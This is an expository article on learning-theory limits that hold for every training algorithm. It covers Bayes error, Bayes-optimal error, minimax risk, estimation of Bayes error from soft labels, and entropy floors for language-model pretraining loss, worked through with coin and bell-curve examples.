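# Limits on learning that hold for every training algorithm

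## What it means for a limit to cover every learning procedure

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples. A spam filter, for instance, is built from emails that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and it is judged by how well it sorts later emails. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well such rules work on new cases. Much of the theory concerns particular methods, such as one way of training one kind of neural network. A smaller body of results applies to all methods. To prove such a result, theorists fix how much information a learner gets and derive an error that no learner can get below, whatever program it runs and however long it runs it.

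Limits of this sort are modeled on those in information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with theorems on storing and sending messages. No code can compress messages below a certain average size and still allow perfect reconstruction, and no code can send information reliably through a noisy line faster than a certain rate. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as seeking "fundamental limits without imposing complexity constraints" and notes that it has since spread to statistical estimation and data analysis. Such a limit can show that a method is close to the best possible, or that there is still room to improve (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*).

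### Learners, predictors and errors

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input, such as the text of an email, and the label that a learner should predict from it. The theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution P. A data set D consists of n such examples. A predictor f is a function that assigns a label to every input, and a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. In classification, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In numerical prediction, it is the squared difference between the predicted and true values.

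The population error of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh example from P. The training error is its average loss on the n examples in D. Subtracting the second from the first gives the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = population error − training error

The goal of learning is a low population error, but a learner can compute only its training error because P is unknown. A spam filter that memorises its training emails has a training error of zero and may still be useless on new emails. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) draws the same contrast between the quantity that training should ideally minimise and the one it does minimise.

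A learning procedure is any rule that turns a data set into a predictor. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat it as a noisy channel whose input is a data set and whose output is a predictor. The channel is noisy because many procedures involve chance, so two runs on the same data may produce different predictors. The definition doesn't require neural networks, gradients or computers. It covers training a language model from random starting weights, copying the label of the most similar stored example, and an exhaustive search that would take billions of years.

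### A problem with only four procedures

In a small enough problem, one can write down every learning procedure. Suppose a workshop makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. A heads-coin lands heads nine times in ten, and a tails-coin lands tails nine times in ten. The learner gets one coin without knowing its kind, sees a single flip, and must predict the next one. The problem has labels but no inputs, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction.

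The data set is either "heads" or "tails", and so is the prediction. A procedure that does not involve chance is defined by its prediction for each of the two data sets, so there are four such procedures.

| Procedure | Population error on a heads-coin | Population error on a tails-coin | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what the flip showed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Predict the opposite | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
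| Always predict heads | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Always predict tails | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The 0.18 is the chance that two flips of the same coin disagree, or 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9. A randomized procedure picks among the four rows at random, so its errors are weighted averages of theirs and cannot beat the best of them in any column. A thousand-layer network trained on the one flip would also match one of these rows or a mixture of them, and its architecture could only affect which one.

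### Four results under one name

Researchers call at least four kinds of result "algorithm-independent". Three are lower bounds on the population error, and one is an upper bound on the generalization gap. They differ in whether the problem or the procedure is fixed first, and in whether the claim concerns one problem, an average over problems, or the worst case.

| Result | Fixed in advance | Claim | Value for the coins |
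|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error (floor) | One distribution | Every predictor has at least this population error | 0.10 |
| Bayes-optimal error (floor) | A prior over distributions, and n | Every procedure has at least this population error on average over the prior and the data | 0.18 after one flip |
| Minimax risk (floor) | A class of distributions, and n | For every procedure, the class contains a distribution on which its average population error is at least this | 0.18 after one flip |
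| Uniform generalisation bound (ceiling) | A set of predictors, n and a confidence level | For every distribution, and every procedure that chooses from the set, the gap is probably no larger than this | 0.05 after 1,000 flips, with 97% confidence |

The Bayes error sets a lower bound on the entries in a single column of the coin table. No entry for the heads-coin is below 0.10, because even a person who knows the coin's kind loses one bet in ten. This bound does not depend on the number of examples, so more data cannot lower it.

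The Bayes-optimal error accounts for the learner's uncertainty about the target. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible targets, here an even chance of either kind of coin, and the Bayes-optimal error is the lowest entry in the column of averages. It falls as data accumulate. After three flips the best procedure is to predict the majority, and its error is about 0.122. Because the limit applies to the average, a procedure can do better on a particular coin. Always predicting heads, for example, has an error of 0.10 on a heads-coin. But no procedure can average below 0.18 over many coins from the workshop after one flip of each. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, study the difference between the Bayes-optimal error and the error of a predictor that knows the target, which for one flip is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, and call it "an algorithm-independent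 quantity".

The minimax risk depends on the largest entry in each row of the table. Every row, and every blend of rows, has an entry of at least 0.18, because its two entries average at least 0.18 and the larger is never below the average. The same argument turns any lower bound on an average into a worst-case lower bound with no new calculation.

The hard problem is chosen after the procedure, so it may differ from one procedure to the next. For example, a coin biased toward tails is a bad case for "always predict heads" but ideal for "always predict tails". Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorem states that for every learning algorithm in binary classification there is a distribution on which it fails. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) puts this theorem into a form that a computer can check. The theorem does not show that a single distribution defeats every algorithm.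 In the textbook theorem, a procedure that ignores its data and happens to output the right labels succeeds on the distribution where another algorithm fails.

The ceiling works differently, because it concerns the gap and leaves the population error free to be anything. In the coin problem there are only two predictors, "heads" and "tails". Scarlett (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Inference, Learning, and Optimization*, outlines the standard argument for a finite list of predictors. For any one of them, the chance that its training error strays from its population error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), and adding up these chances over the list gives at most

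2 × (number of predictors) × e^(−2nε²)

With two predictors, 1,000 flips and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.027. It covers all the predictors on the list at once (a property called uniform convergence), so it holds however a procedure chooses among them. It also holds for any coin, including a fair one. On a fair coin every predictor has a population error of 0.5 and the gap is still probably small, so a small gap is not evidence that a procedure has learnt anything.

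Researchers still use "algorithm-independent" for both floors and ceilings. Scarlett and Cevher use it for floors when they write of "algorithm-independent impossibility results". *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses it for ceilings when it refers to "classical algorithm-independent complexity measures". Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues also use it for ceilings in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), where an algorithm-independent bound depends on the training set and the resulting predictor, but not on how the learner arrived at that predictor.

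### What a limit fixes and what it leaves free

A limit that holds for every learning procedure still depends on the source of the data, the number of examples and the loss. Scarlett and Cevher add that it can also change considerably depending on whether the learner must recover the target exactly or only approximately, and on whether the inputs are fixed beforehand or the learner may pick each new one after seeing the earlier answers.

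A limit on learning depends on what the learner knows at the start as well as on the data. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, derive limits for a teacher-student setting, in which a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs and a "student" must learn from the labels. The student knows the teacher's architecture, the noise level in the labels and the distribution the weights came from, but not the weights themselves. That is far more than anyone knows about a real problem, and it makes the limits apply more widely. A student who knows less cannot do better on average, because a well-informed student could always ignore the extra knowledge. They therefore say the limits hold for "any neural network (and actually any learning procedure)" that learns from such data.

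The same reasoning applies to a network that has already trained on something else. A procedure may contain any fixed ingredient, including old weights. But if the earlier data carried information about the target, they count as part of the learner's evidence, and a lower bound for n examples no longer applies. For example, someone who saw fifty flips of the coin yesterday and one today has fifty-one examples.

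A floor of the kind in the table holds for every learning procedure, however much computing time it uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes deep learning as a coupled system of representation, training dynamics and statistical selection, in which architecture, initialisation, optimiser, data and scale all shape the result. The floor covers every setting of that system except the data. Xu and Raginsky state in their 2020 paper that they set computational issues aside, as does nearly everyone who proves such limits. The procedure that reaches a floor may therefore be far too slow to run, so a real system can sit above the floor even if nobody made a mistake in building it.

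### Two traps in the vocabulary

"Generalisation error" has two meanings. Hellström and colleagues, Scarlett, and Xu and Raginsky in the 2017 paper use it for the gap, while Camilli and colleagues, who work in the tradition of statistical physics, use it for the population error. The procedure "always predict heads" has an average gap of exactly zero because it ignores the data, but its population error over the workshop's coins is 0.5. No positive floor on the average gap can therefore hold for every procedure, so a floor on "generalisation error" that is claimed for every procedure must refer to the population error.

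Readers can also mistake a lower limit on error for an upper one, because papers may call either an upper bound. Camilli and colleagues describe their results as "fundamental upper bounds for the performance" of any network. Good performance means low error, so these are lower bounds on error. The upper bounds in Xu and Raginsky (2017) apply to the generalisation error itself, so they limit how large it can be.

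The term "Bayes risk" is a smaller source of confusion. Xu and Raginsky (2020) use it for the Bayes-optimal error when learning from n examples, while other writers reserve it for the Bayes error of a known distribution.

### How a proof reaches procedures that nobody has listed

Real problems have too many possible learning procedures to list in a table. A proof can still cover them all, because every procedure learns about the target through the data, and information theory has measures of how much the data can reveal about it.

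Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity. If the quantity takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is the sum of p(x) log(1/p(x)), in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. The kind of coin the learner holds has an entropy of 1 bit, and the next flip of a heads-coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, measures how much one distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping them gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

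Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if they were independent. It equals the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. One flip reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between coin and flip is 0.53 bits.

By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The flip carries 0.53 bits about the coin, but a friend who watches it and misreports one result in ten passes on only 0.32 bits.

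For learning, the chain runs from target to data to predictor. Scarlett and Cevher explain that the relation between the target and the learner's output depends on the algorithm and is usually very complicated. The inequality lets a proof use the mutual information between the target and the data instead, which does not depend on the algorithm. If the examples are independent once the target is fixed, this mutual information is at most the sum of what each example provides, so two flips give at most 1.06 bits about the coin, and in fact less. To prove a lower bound on error, it then remains only to link missing information to error.

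Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove a version that concerns error directly. If U is connected to the quantity Y only through V, then the lowest expected loss in predicting Y from U is at least as large as the lowest in predicting it from V. The proof starts with the best rule for predicting Y from U. Someone who sees only V can randomly generate an imitation of U, with the right probabilities given V, and apply that rule to it. The imitation has the same statistical relation to Y as U does, so the expected loss is the same. The best rule for predicting Y from V does at least as well.

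It follows that randomising cannot lower the best achievable average error, so the coin table needed no rows for randomised procedures. An extra example cannot raise that error, because a procedure given n + 1 examples can ignore one. The lemma also applies with the target in place of V, because past flips help predict the next one only by giving information about the kind of coin. Knowing the kind of coin is therefore at least as good as seeing any number of flips. The best error is 0.50 with no flips, 0.18 with one and about 0.122 with three, and it never falls below 0.10, the error that remains when the kind of coin is known.

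## The Bayes error, when the distribution is known

The workshop's coins had no inputs, so one number described each of them. Someone who knows that the coin favours heads still loses one bet in ten. Most problems have inputs, and the chance of losing varies with the input. An email that announces a lottery prize is almost certainly spam, while a shop's newsletter may or may not be. The Bayes error is the average chance of losing for someone who knows the whole distribution P and always makes the better bet.

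### The Bayes classifier

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that the label is 1 when the input is x. A classifier that answers 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier gives the likelier answer everywhere: 1 where η(x) is at least ½, and 0 elsewhere. Its mistakes at x have probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, so

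Bayes error = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

where E stands for the average over inputs. The proof that no classifier does better is nearly complete already. At each x there are only two answers, and the Bayes classifier picks the one that fails less often. A classifier that chooses at random between the two fails at a rate somewhere in between. Since no rival does better at any single input, none does better on average. The argument never mentions how anyone found the classifier, so it covers every learning procedure and every amount of data.

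A classifier h pays for each disagreement with the Bayes classifier, and the price depends on how lopsided the odds are:

population error of h − Bayes error = E[|2η(x) − 1|, counted only where h disagrees with the Bayes classifier]

Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier adds nothing to the probability of error where η is ½, and adds 0.98 where η is 0.99. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a Bayes error of one minus the probability of the most likely class, averaged over inputs.

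Other losses have floors of their own. For squared loss, the expected loss of predicting f(x) splits into two parts:

E[(y − f(x))² given x] = variance of y given x + (f(x) − mean of y given x)²

For squared loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean of the label given x, and the floor is the average conditional variance. For log loss, the predictor assigns a probability to every label, and its loss is log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the label that occurs. Its expected loss at x is the entropy of the label given x plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. That divergence is never negative and is zero when the two match, so the floor is the average of those entropies, called the conditional entropy. For a coin known to land heads 90% of the time, the floor is 0.10 in classification error, 0.09 in squared loss (counting heads as 1 and tails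 as 0) and 0.47 bits in log loss.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose half of all cases are in class "plus" and half in class "minus". A learner measures one feature, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for plus cases and at −1 for minus cases. The two curves cross at zero, so the Bayes classifier predicts "plus" when the feature is positive. It misclassifies a plus case when the feature falls more than one standard deviation below its centre, which happens with probability 0.159. By symmetry, it misclassifies minus cases at the same rate, so the Bayes error is 0.159.

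Suppose we add a second feature of the same strength, independent of the first within each class. The best rule is then to predict the class from the sign of their sum. The sum has centre ±2 and standard deviation √2, so it lands on the wrong side of zero with probability 0.079. With nine such features, the Bayes error would be about 0.001.

If 10% of the labels in the one-feature example are flipped at random, the best rule stays the same. It now disagrees with the recorded label when it was right and the label was flipped, or when it was wrong and the label wasn't. Its error rate rises from 0.159 to 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.9 × 0.159 ≈ 0.227.

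| What the learner has | Classification error | Squared loss | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.159 | 0.112 | 0.51 |
| Only the sign of that feature | 0.159 | 0.134 | 0.63 |
| Two features | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.28 |
| One feature, 10% of labels flipped | 0.227 | 0.162 | 0.72 |

Keeping only the feature's sign doesn't change the classification floor, because the Bayes classifier uses only the sign, but it raises the floors for squared loss and log loss. A forecaster who sees 2.0 should give "plus" a 98% chance and one who sees 0.1 should give it 55%, but a forecaster who sees only "positive" must give it 84% in both cases. The floors for different losses are therefore not interchangeable, although some inequalities connect them. For example, Fano's inequality and the 0.51 bits together imply that the classification error is at least 0.115.

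### The floor belongs to the features and the labels

A Bayes error measures the uncertainty that a given set of inputs leaves about a given set of labels, not the amount of chance in the world. All four rows of the table concern the same two classes, but their Bayes errors differ because the learner saw more or less information or because some labels were recorded wrongly. Similarly, a camera that tracked a coin's spin could correctly predict many of the flips that a person who knows only the bias gets wrong.

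When the input determines the label, the Bayes error is zero. For example, whether a whole number is prime depends only on the number, so η is always 0 or 1. Such a problem can still be hard to learn. A learner that has seen a hundred labelled numbers may do badly on large ones, because the Bayes error does not include error from limited data.

Shrinking an image loses information. If a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog become the same small picture, no classifier can get both right. Xu and Raginsky proved that no processing of the input can lower the Bayes error. Shrinking may raise it, by an amount that depends on how often such collisions happen. That frequency is hard to judge by eye, because a picture that people can't recognize may still contain enough detail for a machine to classify it.

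For ambiguous examples, the Bayes error depends on who supplies the label. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements on each of its sentence pairs. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question about one pair. If the label comes from one person picked at random, the best prediction is "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time. If the label is instead the majority verdict of 100 people from the same population, "yes" is wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

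Human error also differs from the Bayes error. People get tired and lack skills, so their error rate is usually above the Bayes error, and a model can do better than they do without contradicting the limit. Human error can also be lower than the Bayes error for a model's inputs, because people may have more information. For example, a doctor with the patient in the room has more features than a program that gets only the scan.

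If 1% of the answers in a yes-or-no benchmark are wrong at random, no predictor's expected score on fresh questions from the same source can exceed 99%. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as every wolf being labelled "dog", a predictor can learn the pattern. The Bayes error then doesn't rise, and the top-scoring predictor repeats the mistake. Neither case limits the score on one fixed test set, where a predictor can score 100% by memorising the answers, or score above its expected accuracy by luck if the set is small.

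### Estimating the floor from real data

Nobody knows P for photographs or emails, so researchers estimate the Bayes error from samples, but samples alone cannot determine it. If each input appears once with one label, the data are equally consistent with the input fully determining the label and with the label being chosen by chance, just as one flip from each of a thousand coins can't show whether any single coin is biased. Every estimation method therefore relies on some additional assumption.

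The oldest popular method assumes that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied in 1967 the rule that copies the label of the nearest stored example. With endless data, the nearest neighbour of x has practically the same η as x, so the rule is wrong when two independent draws with that probability disagree, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). Averaging this over inputs gives, for two classes,

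Bayes error ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error)

In the one-feature bell-curve problem, the nearest-neighbour error tends to 0.225. That figure alone implies that the Bayes error lies between 0.129 and 0.225, a wide range that contains the true value of 0.159. The bounds hold only in the limit of infinitely many examples, and with images of thousands of pixels the nearest stored example is usually not very near.

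In 2021, Ryan Theisen and colleagues instead fitted a normalising flow to each data set. This is a generative model that turns simple bell-shaped distributions into realistic images by a reversible transformation. Because the transformation is reversible, the generated images have the same Bayes error as the bell-shaped distributions, which a computer can calculate. By adjusting the flow, the researchers could also make similar data sets with almost any Bayes error. Leading classifiers came very close to the optimum on some of these data sets but not on others. The calculated Bayes error is exact for the generated images, but whether it applies to real photographs depends on how well the flow models them.

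The most direct method estimates the Bayes error from its formula. In 2023, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed collecting soft labels, the probabilities η(x) for a sample of inputs, and averaging min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. The method doesn't need the inputs themselves, which helps with private data such as medical records, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of pixels in an image. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the average is within 0.007 of the Bayes error with 95% confidence.

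Exact soft labels don't exist in practice, so Ishida and colleagues replaced each one with the share of "yes" votes among m annotators, which always biases the estimate downward. If an input's label is a fair toss-up, a single vote makes it look certain, and the estimate is 0 instead of 0.5. With 50 votes, the share still strays from one half enough to lower the average estimate to 0.44. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias is large only for inputs near the toss-up point and shrinks in proportion to 1/m elsewhere. For a typical image benchmark with 10,000 images and about 50 votes each, the new guarantee caps the bias at 0.00276. The earlier one allowed up to 0.557, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 0.5.

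### When the votes come from the wrong distribution

That benchmark was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which the researchers merged into animals and vehicles. The soft labels came from CIFAR-10H, for which other researchers had collected 47 to 63 human classifications of each test image. When Ushio and colleagues put these labels into the formula, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing Vision Transformer.

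Too few votes cannot explain the high estimate, since that bias only pushes estimates down. Ushio and colleagues attribute it to how the two sets of labels were made. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for each class name, shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and then asked people to remove the wrong ones, so the label belongs to the original photograph. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken version and often had to guess. The Vision Transformer also saw only the shrunken version, but it recovered the original label almost every time. The shrunken pictures therefore almost always contained enough information to identify the label, and the votes measured how hard blurry pictures are for people to read.

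The proposed correction uses only the order of the vote shares. It assumes that an image with a higher true probability of being an animal also has a higher vote share, and it needs one original label per image. The method sorts the images by vote share, then uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the original labels in squared error. Suppose five images have animal vote shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and original labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error is 0.28 with the raw vote shares and 0.20 with the corrected probabilities.

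Ushio and colleagues proved that when the ordering assumption holds, the error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of images. They also showed that the estimate can still be wrong when the corrected probabilities are calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that 70% of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 have the label 1. If two classes of equal size never overlap, assigning 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is then 0.5 when the true Bayes error is zero.

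Within each pool, min{η, 1 − η} is the share of images for which the majority answer is wrong, so the corrected estimate equals the error rate of the best single cutoff on the vote share (in the example, one image in five). A vote is a noisy reading of the image, so a predictor that uses only the vote can't beat the best one that uses the image. If the ordering assumption fails, the estimate will therefore tend to be too high.

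The same reading applies to a data set of 32,829 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for which Ushio and colleagues used average review scores as the soft labels and the final decisions as the hard ones. The result measures how often the best cutoff on the score disagrees with the conference's decision. They interpret it as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would accept bad papers or reject good ones, but the data don't include which papers were good.

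To compare estimators on real data, where the Bayes error is unknown, the researchers used FeeBee, a test that Cedric Renggli and colleagues devised in 2021. It replaces a fraction ν of the labels with fair coin flips, which changes the Bayes error from e to (1 − ν)e + ν/2. Since e lies between zero and the error of the best known classifier, the new Bayes error must lie in a known range, and an estimator is penalized when its estimate falls outside that range. Isotonic regression had penalties of 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Beta calibration, which assumes a particular family of curves, had penalties of 0.024 and 0.088.

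### Floors for unbalanced classes

The error rate is not very informative when one class is rare. In the bell-curve problem with only 1% plus cases, always answering "minus" gives an error of 1%, and the Bayes error is only slightly lower. Two other measures don't have this problem. The balanced error rate (BER) is the average of the error rates on plus cases and on minus cases. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a scoring rule ranks a random plus case above a random minus case. Here the best possible BER is 0.159 and the best possible AUC is 0.921, however rare the plus cases are.

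In September 2026 the same group extended the soft-label method to both measures. With θ for the share of the positive class, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, showed that

best BER = E[½ min{η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ)}]

and derived a similar formula for AUC that averages over pairs of inputs. Rare classes make the estimates less certain. With 10,000 exact soft labels, their guarantee for AUC is about ±0.04 at 95% confidence if the classes are equal, but ±0.19 if one class makes up 1%. In a simulation with 10,000 points, a positive share of 20% and deliberately distorted soft labels, isotonic regression brought the estimates back close to the true values. The uncorrected estimates were off by roughly ten times the width of the confidence intervals.

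Ushio and colleagues' extension of FeeBee to the two measures is less settled, because the score depends on how often the injected noise labels are positive. They compared two unbiased BER formulas on six real data sets and checked whether the one with the smaller sampling variance got the better score. It did on one data set when half of the noise labels were positive, and on five when they averaged over many noise settings. They recommend the average.

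### Estimates that models have beaten

Models have achieved errors below two published estimates of the Bayes error, the CIFAR-10H figure and one for Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST estimate used a cruder correction that sorts probabilities into 25 bins, and it was well above the test error of a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because either the estimate is too high or the model's measured error is too low, through luck or exposure to the test answers.

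The Vision Transformer made 5 mistakes on 10,000 images, so its population error could plausibly be anything from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Chance could therefore explain a score below an estimated floor of 0.08%, but not one below a floor of 1%. Training on the test answers is harder to rule out. Ushio and colleagues point out in both papers that a score near or beyond the estimated optimum may mean that the model trained on the test set, so Bayes-error estimates can also serve as a warning. The warning is only as reliable as the estimate, though. Anyone who had trusted the raw CIFAR-10H votes would have wrongly suspected a classifier of training on the test set.

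### The entropy of text as a floor for language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses log loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss or log-perplexity.

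The lowest log loss a language model can reach is the conditional entropy of the next token given the preceding text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* splits the loss per token into this minimum, which is the entropy rate of the human writers the model imitates, and the KL divergence between the model and those writers. The entropy rate is also Shannon's limit on compression. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, notes that a model's total log loss on a text, in bits, is the length to which the model could compress it, and that arithmetic coding, a standard method, gets within a couple of bits of that length on long texts.

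The floor here also depends on the information available to the predictor. More preceding text, or knowing who the author is, can lower the floor but not raise it. The floor depends as well on the unit over which the loss is averaged. If two models each have a total loss of 60 bits on a passage, one that splits it into 25 tokens has a loss of 2.4 bits per token, and one that splits it into 20 has a loss of 3.0.

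Shannon had readers guess successive letters and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978, Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and got about 1.3. DeepMind's model Chinchilla reached 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of web pages in 2022, and one byte is roughly one character. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but the 1978 figure measured how well the gamblers predicted and is clearly not a floor for text in general.

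The scaling-law papers of 2020 to 2022 replaced human guessers with curve fitting. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted pretraining loss in 2020 with a pure power law in model size, and remarked that it would have to flatten before it reached zero. Later that year Tom Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the power law and interpreted it as the entropy of the data. By this measure, they concluded, models with a billion parameters were already nearly Bayes-optimal for photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The best-known constant comes from the Chinchilla paper. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it gave

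loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Only 0.25 of that would ever go away with more parameters and more data. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same formula to the same experiments in 2024, the constant came out at 1.82.

Such constants, which many people called "irreducible", are values that a formula approaches as a single recipe, with its architecture, data mixture and tokens, is scaled up without limit. Another recipe may approach a lower value, so these constants are not error floors like the Bayes error. At best, each is an upper limit on the entropy, and estimating it requires extrapolating far beyond the models that anyone had trained.

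Much better evidence on this appeared in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss and argued that AI developers should use this loss as a common yardstick for safety standards. Two days later the evaluation organisation METR analysed the numbers in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. The analysis fits two straight lines, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year, and now grows by about 17%.

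Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone fitting a curve to this record in late 2025 might have put a constant just below that plateau as the floor. The models from GPT-5.3 onward would then have fallen below it.

We still can't tell from the data where the real floor is. A straight line falling at 0.156 a year eventually crosses zero, but code can't have zero entropy, because programmers choose names and comments that the preceding text doesn't determine. The decline must therefore slow at some point, though we can't yet tell when. We also can't use the line to refit a scaling law, because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka wished for the same plot against training compute.

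There are also doubts about the curve itself. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that the held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more mundane account of the bend. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. I don't think we need to choose between the accounts here, because on either one the plateau came from OpenAI's methods and not from the entropy of code.

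On December 4 Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. He also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The entropy of text therefore limits only how well a model can predict text. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning, while the pretraining loss hardly moved.

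## The Bayes-optimal error, when data are limited

Someone who knows the data distribution can reach the Bayes error, but a learner with n examples usually cannot, because many distributions could have produced the same examples. The Bayes-optimal error is an average over the targets that a learner might face, so a theorist must state which targets occur, and how often, before calculating it.

### From prior to posterior

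Call the unknown target W. It may be one number, such as the bias of a coin, or a long list of parameters. Once the data D are in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, which is the updated probability of each possible target w:

posterior probability of w = prior probability of w × probability of D under w ÷ overall probability of D

The workshop in the opening section made only two kinds of coin. Suppose it now makes coins of every bias from 0 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), all equally common. The learner sees n flips of one coin and predicts the next flip with a number between 0 and 1. Heads counts as 1, tails as 0, and the loss is squared error. After k heads in n flips, the posterior mean of the bias is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. Seven heads in ten flips give 0.667 rather than 0.7, because the prior pulls the estimate toward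 0.5.

### Why no procedure beats the posterior mean

Fix the data D and a new input x, and let a be the number that some procedure answers. Average the squared loss over every target that could have produced D, weighted by the posterior:

E[(y − a)² given D and x] = variance of y given D and x + (a − mean of y given D and x)²

The loss splits as it did for a known distribution in the previous section, except that the mean and the variance now also include the uncertainty about the target. The first term doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero only when a equals the mean, so for these data no answer has a lower expected loss than the posterior mean.

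A procedure chooses an answer for every D and x. No procedure has a lower expected loss than the Bayes-optimal one on any single data set, so none has a lower loss on average over data sets. Randomising the answer only adds the variance of the randomness to the expected loss. Even a network with billions of weights, given ten flips, has an average loss over the workshop's coins at least as high as that of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

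Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, treats other losses in the same way. The optimal answers are those of the previous section, with the posterior in place of the known distribution. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, see an advantage of the Bayesian approach in the fact that the prior and the loss determine the best procedure. A theorist can then study that procedure's error even when nobody could run it.

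The best prediction may not match any possible target. In the workshop with two kinds of coin, a learner who has seen one head should give the next head a probability of 0.82, although every coin there lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1.

### The floor for a coin of unknown bias

A learner who knows the bias w has an expected squared loss of w(1 − w), which averages 1/6 over all the coins. A learner who has only the flips also pays the average posterior variance of the bias. If m is the posterior mean, that variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). Every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely under this prior, and averaging over them gives 1/(6(n + 2)). Therefore

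Bayes-optimal error = 1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2))

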